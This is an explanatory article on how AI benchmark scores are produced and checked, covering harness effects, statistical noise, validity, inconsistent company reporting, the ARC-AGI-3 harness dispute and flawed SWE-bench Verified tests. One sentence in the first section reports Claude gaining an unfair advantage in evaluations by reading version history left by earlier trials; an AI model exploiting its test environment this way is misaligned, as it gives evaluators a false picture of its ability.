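# Checking AI Evaluations: Audits, Reproducibility and the Incentives Behind Benchmarks

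## How an AI evaluation is built, and what checking one requires

An AI evaluation is a test in which an evaluator gives an AI system an input and applies a scoring rule to the output. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tests with one scoring rule, which lets people compare models with each other and over time. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, buyers read them before choosing one, and governments have begun to write benchmarks into their rules.

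Most people who rely on an evaluation score had no part in producing it. To check it, they need to know exactly what someone ran, whether a second run would give the same score, and whether the tasks and marking were sound. Knowing how a score is produced helps explain why it can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

### From one task to a percentage

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example of a coding task in which an agent must fix a login system that lets people in when the password field is empty. The task consists of a written description of the fault, the program's code, and two small test programs. One tries to log in with an empty password and the other with no password at all, and the agent succeeds if the system refuses both.

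A language model only produces text, so it relies on the software around it, called the harness, to open files and run commands. The harness sends the model the task description and a list of tools, such as tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. When the model's reply names a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model replies that the work is finished or the run reaches a limit on steps or cost. The commands run in an environment, a closed-off computer system that contains the code and any other files the evaluator left there. Environments differ in how much internet access they allow. One complete attempt at a task is a trial, and the full record of its steps is the transcript.

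The grader then determines whether the attempt passes. On coding benchmarks, the grader is usually a test program. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 tasks, gives models real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and a trial passes only if the model's change fixes the bug and breaks nothing that worked before. If 400 of the 500 trials pass, the published score is 80%. When a test program can't grade the attempt, evaluators use an answer key, human markers, or a second language model with a written marking scheme.

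Changing any of these parts can change the score, sometimes by a lot, even when the model stays the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran Devstral-2, a coding model from the French company Mistral, on SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses. It solved 63.5% of the tasks in a minimal harness they had written themselves and 34.9% in another called R2E-Gym. A score for Devstral-2 therefore applies only to the harness used to measure it. Settings also affect the score. When the researchers lowered the temperature (the setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words) from 1.0 to 0 for a different model, DeepSWE-preview, its score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

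Faults in the environment and the grader are harder to notice. Anthropic reports that in some internal evaluations Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history left by earlier trials, which is why each trial should start from a clean environment. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research, Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then noticed, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With the grading repaired and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Because both changed at once, we cannot tell from these scores how much of the increase came from repairing the grader, but the first score was plainly a poor measure of the model's ability.

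### Traceable, reproducible, auditable

A score is traceable if a reader can follow it back to the exact model, data version, harness and settings that produced it. It is reproducible if other people who repeat the evaluation get the same score, within statistical noise. An evaluation is auditable if someone other than its author can inspect its tasks, grader, environment and transcripts.

Traceability mostly requires keeping records. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends recording the model version, the provider that serves the model, the commit hash (a fingerprint of the exact state of the code), the prompts, and the settings for generating and scoring answers. It also recommends numbering the versions of the evaluation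 itself. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different input length limits or numerical precision, which can materially change its capabilities.

Even with good records, outsiders cannot reproduce a score without access to the model. If a developer publishes every item on that list but withdraws the model a month later, nobody outside the company can run the evaluation again.

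A reproducible score can still be wrong. If the answer key to a 500-question arithmetic benchmark has thirty errors, every laboratory that repeats the evaluation will get the same score, with correct answers to those thirty questions marked as mistakes each time. If the key is secret, outsiders cannot audit the evaluation, and rerunning it will not reveal the errors. But secrecy helps protect against contamination, which is a model's exposure in training to the tasks or answers it is later tested on. Contamination can raise a score without any gain in ability, and a held-out set that developers never see guards against it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a testing programme on this principle, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This design makes an evaluation harder to check unless the operator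 lets a trusted outsider see the tasks.

An evaluation can also be auditable even when its score cannot be traced to a specific model. A university group might publish its tasks, its grader and all its transcripts, but identify the model only by the name of a commercial service whose owner sometimes replaces the model behind that name. A reader could then check how every answer was graded without knowing which model gave it.

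When NIST released draft guidance for comment in January 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge".

### How much of a score is noise

"Within statistical noise" needs a number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar tasks that nobody has written down. If the grader marks each task right or wrong, and a model gets a share p of n tasks right, the standard error of the score is

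SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and the range from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it is the usual 95% confidence interval. For 80% on 500 tasks, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) is about 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points, and the interval runs from roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. For 88% on 43 tasks, √(0.88 × 0.12 / 43) is about 0.05, or 5 points, and the interval runs from 78% to almost 98%. (With 43 tasks the formula is itself rough, since it rests on a theorem about large samples.)

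The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, which they often aren't. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and when Miller accounted for this, the standard error was three times as large.

Comparing two models takes more data than most people would guess. If each scores about 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is √2 times 1.8, or about 2.5 points, so a gap has to reach roughly five points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. An easy remedy is to compare the models task by task. The same tasks tend to be hard for both models, so much of the noise cancels. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Comparing two overall percentages can detect only differences of about 11 points or more; pairing the results by task and averaging over repeated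 trials lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. To pair the results, a reader needs both models' results on each task, not just their overall percentages.

Repeated trials remove one part of the noise and leave another. A model may solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, and averaging over more trials wears that variation away. But the benchmark's author also happened to pick these 500 tasks and not 500 others of the same kind, which might have been a little easier or harder for this model, and running the same tasks again does nothing about that. In Miller's notation, with K trials per task,

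variance of the score = ( Var(x) + E[σ²] / K ) / n

where Var(x) stands for how much the model's chance of success differs from task to task, and E[σ²] for how much its results vary on the same task. Only the second term shrinks as K grows. More tasks shrink both.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each combination of model, harness and temperature ten times on the same 500 tasks, and the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Even at temperature 0, which in theory makes a model's output fully predictable, the runs differed because of rounding and the way servers process many requests together. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Miller's formula gives a standard error of 2.12 points for a single run at that level. Squaring that gives a variance of about 4.5, of which roughly 2.25 (1.5²) comes from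 the model's inconsistency and the other 2.25 from the choice of tasks. Running each task ten times cuts the model's part of the variance to a tenth and lowers the standard error from 2.1 points to 1.6. Even a thousand trials per task would not lower it below 1.5, because the variance from the choice of tasks would remain.

Whether the choice of tasks should count as noise depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The choice of tasks adds uncertainty to a claim that a model is good at fixing bugs, but not to a claim that it solves 80% of these 500 tasks. For the narrower claim, the simple formula overstates the uncertainty. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark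 accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and people who publish scores rarely specify which they mean.

None of this arithmetic reveals a faulty grader. A test program that rejects a correct solution will reject it in every trial, so more trials only make the wrong score look more precise.

### Whether the test measures what its name claims

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test for things like personality that nobody can observe directly. Benchmarks for "reasoning" or "safety" raise the same difficulty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of testing a model with questions from a mathematics exam that bars calculators. Such exams use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score would not predict how the model does with larger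 numbers, where language models struggle.

They reviewed 445 benchmarks to see how authors deal with the problem. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, dated 2018 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers chose the final 445 and filled in a detailed questionnaire on each.

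Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but close to half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases the benchmark was built from whatever data was at hand, and in another 27.0% this was partly so. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so the calculations above are missing from most of this literature. Some evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure appeared in 53.4% of the papers.

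These counts cover only what the papers report, and a benchmark whose paper never mentions validity may still measure its subject well. The reviewers' judgments were also not very consistent. On 46 papers that were read twice, agreement corrected for chance averaged 0.52, where 1 would be perfect, so the decimals in the results mean little. But the gap on statistical testing is wide enough that it would remain even if reviewers disagreed a good deal. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

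Validity also depends on how far people generalize from a result. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example. They judge it generally valid for school mathematics but are more doubtful about treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. They also note that models did markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, which probably indicates contamination. Correlations are one way to test such interpretations. Scores should correlate strongly with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and much less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two checks to fifty-six benchmarks.

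### What a score is worth, and to whom

A high score helps a developer sell its model. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. A benchmark's creator gains standing, and some influence over what the field works on next, when developers report scores on it. A leaderboard operator, who ranks many models, needs companies to keep submitting them and readers to keep believing the ranking. An independent evaluator's product is the score itself, and its value depends on the evaluator's reputation for accuracy and often on access that developers can refuse. A buyer uses the score to avoid testing every model on their own work. A regulator can attach legal duties to the score. The EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks to identify general-purpose models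 that pose systemic risks, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the code of practice under the Act requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility as well as validity.

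## The same benchmark run under different conditions in company announcements

When a company launches a model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of its older models and its rivals. The scores in a row are comparable only if all the models were tested under the same conditions, and often they were not. On SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task coding benchmark, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all used different methods, and Anthropic changed its own at nearly every release.

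| Release | Tasks run | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Claude 4 | 500 | No planning tool; reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Apparently as for Claude 4; average of 5 trials |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning on; average of 25 trials |
| Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort; average of 5 trials |
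| OpenAI's models from o3-mini on | 477 | Average of 4 trials, where OpenAI gave details |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Command line, file tool and submit tool; average of 10 trials |

"Reasoning" here is the setting that lets a model write out its work privately and at length before it acts. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists its score in a table with other models' scores, but only the scores for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are comparable with each other. Any gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 combines the effect of a new model with the effect of turning reasoning on.

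The number of trials probably matters least, because it affects how steady a score is but not how high it is on average. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs for DeepSWE-preview. With that much variation, an average of 4 trials has a standard deviation of 0.75 points and an average of 25 trials has one of 0.3, so either is steady enough for most purposes.

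Leaving tasks out can distort a score more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. Suppose a model averages 80% on those 477 tasks, solving 0.8 × 477 = 381.6 of them in an average trial. If it would have failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the whole benchmark is 381.6 / 500, or 76.3%. If it would have solved them all, its score is 404.6 / 500, or 80.9%. Neither extreme is likely. Solving half of the missing tasks would give a score of 78.6%, and solving 80% of them would keep it at 80%. But OpenAI did not drop the tasks at random, and tasks that are awkward to run may also be unusually hard or easy to solve.

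When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it published scores of 74.9% for the new model and 69.1% for o3, according to PC Gamer. OpenAI could fairly compare the two because both ran on the same 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. But GPT-5 might have been ahead of or behind a rival that scored 75% on all 500, because its own score on the full benchmark could have been anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%, depending on how many of the other 23 tasks it solved.

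OpenAI also changed how it tested its models on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, from one release to the next. For o1, it used majority voting, in which the model answered each question 64 times and its most common answer counted. For o3, it used 8 answers. By GPT-5, it had apparently dropped the voting and given the model tools. OpenAI warned in a footnote against directly comparing scores obtained with and without tools.

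### What moves a score, and how far

Some of these differences turn out to be harmless. Epoch AI compared how four widely used evaluation libraries run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The libraries word the instructions differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, with various prompts and temperatures, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, that difference was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. Developers' reported scores on GPQA-Diamond also match those from independent runs. For a simple question-and-answer test, the company's own figure therefore seems to be a fair guide.

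The harness matters far more on agentic benchmarks, where the model works through many steps with tools. Switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model. By comparison, OpenAI's published gap between GPT-5 and o3 was only 5.8 points.

The company that serves the model can make an even larger difference. Anyone may host an open model and sell access to it through an API, which lets other people's software send it requests. Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond on several open models through different hosts and averaged four runs for each. Its chart for GLM-4.6 covers 15 hosts, and The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* puts the scores at around 80% to below 40%. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers. Others refused requests that came too quickly, or set a lower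 limit on answer length than they advertised. One host never received the reasoning effort setting for gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

The risk to a careful evaluator is smaller than a 40-point gap suggests. Epoch AI wanted to measure the hosts, so it retried each failed request up to three times and marked it as a wrong answer if it still failed. It normally clears such errors before publishing scores on its public benchmarking site. A less careful evaluator might not notice the errors, which were more common with new models, the ones whose scores readers most want.

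A model can score lower when it is tested through a generic interface. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a benchmark in which a second model plays a customer, through MiniMax's own API than through the standard format that most evaluation software uses. MiniMax made this measurement itself and has a reason to prefer the higher score. The difference still raises a question that OpenAI and the operator of a well-known benchmark argued over in 2026, which is whether evaluators should give every model the same plain harness or give each one the features its developer built for it.

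### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. The games come without instructions, so a player must experiment to learn how the pieces behave and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with human testers. ARC Prize publishes some of the games and keeps others, called the Semi-Private set, for testing leading models. The set is called semi-private because the models' owners receive the games through their APIs during a test and must agree not to keep them.

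OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and on the same day the foundation published its results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Semi-Private scores for two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
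| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in how much earlier context the model keeps. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. OpenAI had examined the official harness in July, when its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

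The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. It also uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary and lets the model continue from there. When OpenAI made these two changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text.

For Astra, memory mattered more than reasoning effort. It scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness than at maximum effort in the Standard one. The Provider Adapter harness also cost less to run, at $18,817 for a score of 99.9%, compared with $26,098 for 62.7% in the Standard harness.

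OpenAI and ARC Prize presented these results differently. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, says in its opening paragraph that Astra is "saturating" the benchmark at 99.9%. The results table lists that score beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and only a footnote mentions that Astra used a different harness. ARC Prize put both of Astra's scores in its first sentence and treats the Standard harness as the basis for comparing companies. The comparison between 99.9% and 7.8% nevertheless spread widely. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it had repeated the comparison without the caveat, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the proper one.

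The comparison with Opus 5 also needs correcting for effort level. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives only a high-effort score, 30.2%, because the foundation had little time for testing. The closest match is Astra's high-effort score in the Standard harness, which was 54.8%. Astra is still well ahead, but by about 25 points rather than 70.

ARC Prize argues for the Standard harness on the grounds that the benchmark should measure the model, not the ingenuity of the people who built software around it. When the benchmark launched, the foundation had evidence that such software can mislead. The Decoder reports that in testing with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The foundation also believes that a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard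 harness's minimal conditions.

OpenAI argues that nobody uses its models this way. It trains them to keep their reasoning, and ChatGPT and its coding product Codex both do so. The human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a moment before. The Duke result is a weak argument against the Provider Adapter harness, which contains nothing specific to the games and uses features that any developer can switch on. The plain harness, meant to give every model equal conditions, may have favoured Anthropic. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had reached OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features of the Claude API.

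Both scores are therefore valid, but they measure different things. The 99.9% is the relevant score for a developer who wants to know what Astra can do in a well-built product, and the Standard figures are the right ones for ranking models. OpenAI's table mixes the two, which isn't justified under any interpretation of either harness. To rank the models at their best, somebody would have to run Sol and Opus 5 on the Semi-Private games, each with its own developer's memory features. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, which suggests that such a test would narrow the gap.

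There are also reasons for caution about ARC Prize's own numbers. Its testing policy is to use a single run rather than an average, which may be why Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort in the Standard harness. The same policy caps each Semi-Private run at $10,000, yet every run in the Astra results cost at least $17,000. But outsiders know about these oddities because ARC Prize publishes its harness code, costs and game replays.

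### Launch week

OpenAI repeatedly changed the scores in its launch post after publishing it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post for the magazine Fortune. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% later that afternoon, and 4.2% again the next day. The score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a small set of very hard mathematics problems, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an internal hacking test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI then said it might restore the lower figure because the higher one came from a level of reasoning that customers could not buy.

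OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation scores vary by a few points depending on the model version, the harness and the run. It said it had corrected the post to give its best estimate of what the released model can do. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised either. The model, the harness and the grading are all still changing in the last days before a launch, so methods can easily drift. For example, if a server fault spoils three of ten planned trials, a team may report five because the rest of the company is waiting to launch.

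Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, suspected "benchmaxxing", in which a company reruns an evaluation under different conditions to get the highest score. They said it is quick to do and good for marketing. A high score can help with sales and hiring, and Forlini notes that OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027.

The archived copies don't show which explanation is right. Several changes favoured OpenAI, such as the brief fall in Fable 5.1's mathematics score. But two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a health benchmark, and OpenAI reversed the most flattering changes within a day. A company only trying to look good would be unlikely to do that, although OpenAI may have been reacting to the attention. OpenAI could have removed most of the suspicion by stating what had changed in the evaluation each time it revised a number, as Chen recommends.

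OpenAI discloses one form of selection, stating in the post that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". The draft it sent to journalists gave 98.6% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the same as ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, while the published post uses the 99.9% from high effort. Reporting the highest of six noisy results tends to overstate a model's performance, though here by little more than a point.

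Companies are also free to choose which benchmarks they report. Eight rows in OpenAI's tables are for tests it labels as internal, which outsiders cannot rerun. Reuel and Hardy complained that the system card doesn't even give the number of questions in the internal hallucination test. EconoTimes (2026) points out that OpenAI reported no result for GDPval, its own benchmark of paid professional work, although its definition of human-level AI refers to economic work. The omission proves nothing by itself, but it looks more significant given TNW's account of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, in which Astra did worse than Sol on an economically weighted set of tasks. OpenAI did publish some unfavorable results, though. Fable 5.1 beat Astra by 65.0% to 57.2% on the exam benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, and by more than four points on Artificial Analysis's overall index.

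Rivals' scores also come from a mixture of methods. For BenchCAD, a design benchmark, OpenAI used Claude scores that reflect three modifications Anthropic had made to the test. For OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it rejected Anthropic's modified version and used the official settings. On the health benchmark, it ran the Claude models itself and used an OpenAI model as the grader. OpenAI discloses each of these choices in a footnote, but hardly anyone who sees the table in a news story or a screenshot will find them.

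### Outside evaluators and common records

One proposed remedy is for outside organisations to run the evaluations that companies publish at launch. The developer would give the evaluator access to the model at least a week beforehand and name the benchmarks it wanted run. The evaluator would use one standard method for every company and commit to publishing the results on launch day. If the developer preferred its own harness, the evaluator would run the benchmarks both ways and report both sets of results. The evaluator would take money from companies, governments and donors without depending on any one of them, and the companies would hold no seats on its board. Until such organisations exist, developers could agree on common methods and publish a joint set of results for their current and older models.

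The proposal for an independent evaluator is modelled on Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for cars since 1997. Carmakers at first objected that no car could get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. Euro NCAP changes its tests from time to time and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable, which most AI developers don't do for their benchmark results. AI companies have little reason to join voluntarily while they all benefit from vague comparisons, but large customers could put pressure on them by refusing to buy models without outside results. The evaluator would also need a way to verify that the model it tested is the one the company released.

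ARC Prize already works much like this. It set up ARC Prize Verified so that only scores from its own hidden tests would count as official. AI companies are among its donors, but its policy gives them no say in what it tests or when it publishes, and bars staff with a personal interest in a company from decisions about it. With Astra, it did almost everything in the proposal, including using two harnesses and publishing the same day. OpenAI still led with the higher score and set it beside rivals' scores from the other harness. An outside evaluator can produce both results but can't control which one a company puts first in its announcement.

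A common reporting format would make such mismatches easier to spot. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, describe a public system, led in part by the same Anka Reuel who criticised the Astra post, that gathers scores from many sources into one record. It files each score under the exact test behind it. "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", for example, becomes GPT-5's accuracy on the advanced portion of a particular 500-problem version of MATH, as reported by Artificial Analysis. The system then attaches four signals:

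- Reproducibility: whether the record includes the basic settings for a rerun, such as temperature and the limit on answer length, plus the harness and a few other details for agentic tests.
- Reporting completeness: how many of 28 items of documentation exist for the benchmark, including its purpose and known limitations.
- Provenance: whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and what risks the benchmark carries.
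- Comparability: whether scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5%, and which settings differ between them.

The analysis covered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the roughly 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to rerun the test. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported a score for the same model and benchmark. The developers' records in those cases contained none of these settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

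These figures describe what reached the database, which depends on conversion software, copies of leaderboards and contributions from volunteers. A setting that a company mentions only in a footnote could easily be left out. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation items, but this result depends heavily on the system's own coverage. Much of the documentation comes from separate benchmark cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one, so the median benchmark almost certainly had none.

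The finding about who reports scores is more reliable. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had published a result, so it couldn't be compared with another. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for statistical noise, so some of those differences are probably due to chance. Scores that only the developer had reported were most common on agentic benchmarks, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Epoch AI found that changing the harness can move a score on agentic benchmarks by 11 or 15 points.

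## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and the flaws in their tests

Flawed tests would make SWE-bench Verified scores unreliable even if every company used the same harness and settings. OpenAI helped build the benchmark in 2024, but in February 2026 declared it unfit for leading models and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Five months later, it withdrew that recommendation. Both times, its reviewers had found many tests that reject correct answers.

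### How a merged code change becomes a task

On an open-source project, a user reports a fault in an "issue", and a programmer proposes a fix in a "pull request", which the maintainers then merge into the code. The pull request usually includes tests for the fix. SWE-bench, published in 2023, turned 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects into tasks. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and pass with the programmer's fix, so they show whether the fault is gone. The rest pass both before and after the fix, and catch damage to other features. The model's change has to pass all of them.

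The programmer wrote the tests to check one particular fix, often after a discussion that isn't included in the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they were missing something. The maintainers decided to retire the setting, and the hidden test requires a warning in the exact words they chose. A model has almost no chance of working out those words from the issue.

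To remove such tasks, OpenAI and the benchmark's authors had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks chosen at random. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified its description was and how likely its tests were to reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 removed the task. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for their descriptions and 61.1% for their tests. These and other faults eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. To reach 500, OpenAI kept as many of the longest tasks as it could and drew the rest at random. GPT-4o, its leading model at the time, had scored 16% on the original benchmark and scored 33.2% on the new one. OpenAI also published all the ratings, so anyone could see why a task was kept or removed.

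The three kinds of fault that OpenAI set out to fix all make scores too low. The developers could report other problems in a free-text box, such as tests that a model could easily game, but they didn't rate how thoroughly the tests checked a fix. OpenAI focused on faults that lower scores for a safety reason. It used the benchmark to judge whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous and didn't want to underestimate them. This focus also benefits OpenAI because it advertises its scores.

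### The 138 tasks that o3 kept failing

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI ran o3, one of its older reasoning models, on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

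OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests were too narrow and required details of the programmer's own solution. In another 26, the tests were too wide and checked for features the description did not mention. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% is the share of reviewed tasks that were flawed, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applied it to the whole benchmark. OpenAI selected these tasks because a good model kept failing them, and unfair tests are one of the main reasons a good model fails. The engineers found that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are flawed. They did not review the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests must accept at least one solution, but the tests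 might still reject other correct solutions or accept wrong ones.

Even 82 bad tasks are enough to make comparisons between leading models unreliable. A model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time. The six-point gain that OpenAI described as slow progress amounts to 30 tasks, so a model could gain as much by somehow passing just over a third of the flawed ones.

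One of the too-narrow tests belongs to pylint-4551, a task from the Python code checker pylint. The issue is a request for pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws diagrams of a program, to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, but the test file imports the function near the top. If a model's solution draws the diagrams correctly but gives the function another name, Python stops with an import error before running any of the file's tests.

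The tests for sympy-18199 cover more than the task description. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. With a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17, for example, 0⁵ and 289 both leave no remainder when divided by 17. The fix is small, but the pull request also fixed two other issues, and its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the fix described and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

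Both tasks passed the 2024 review, so none of the three developers who read each one can have rated its faults as more than minor. A reviewer who sees the fix alongside the tests can easily overlook that the tests require a particular function name, because the fix supplies it. Sixty-four runs by a capable model are a good way to find tasks that need another review.

### Evidence of contamination

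OpenAI's other complaint was that models had already seen the answers. OpenAI first noticed this when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for. In its private reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Such knowledge is especially useful on a flawed task because it supplies the detail missing from the description.

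To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each task's identifier, description, tests and "gold patch" (the programmer's original fix), and up to 15 turns to try different prompts for drawing out details. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information the response contained. Where the contamination looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

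All three models reproduced parts of some descriptions or fixes, but the examples OpenAI published are not equally convincing. Gemini produced details of the description and the fix, including the exact line numbers, when given only an identifier in SWE-bench's own format. This suggests that it was trained on the benchmark itself. GPT-5.2-Chat produced the exact condition added in a Django fix, but every later version of Django presumably contains that code, so training on Django would be enough to reproduce it. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. The fix deleted those lines, so any model trained on an earlier version of Astropy could have reproduced them, though OpenAI presents this as recall of the fix. GPT-5's question had also already mentioned that the change stopped an automatic conversion.

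OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, and a model that can recite a fix under questioning won't necessarily use it during a test. The probe shows contamination in models from three companies, but not how much it raised their scores. OpenAI's evidence therefore doesn't fully support its statement that gains on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real-world ability.

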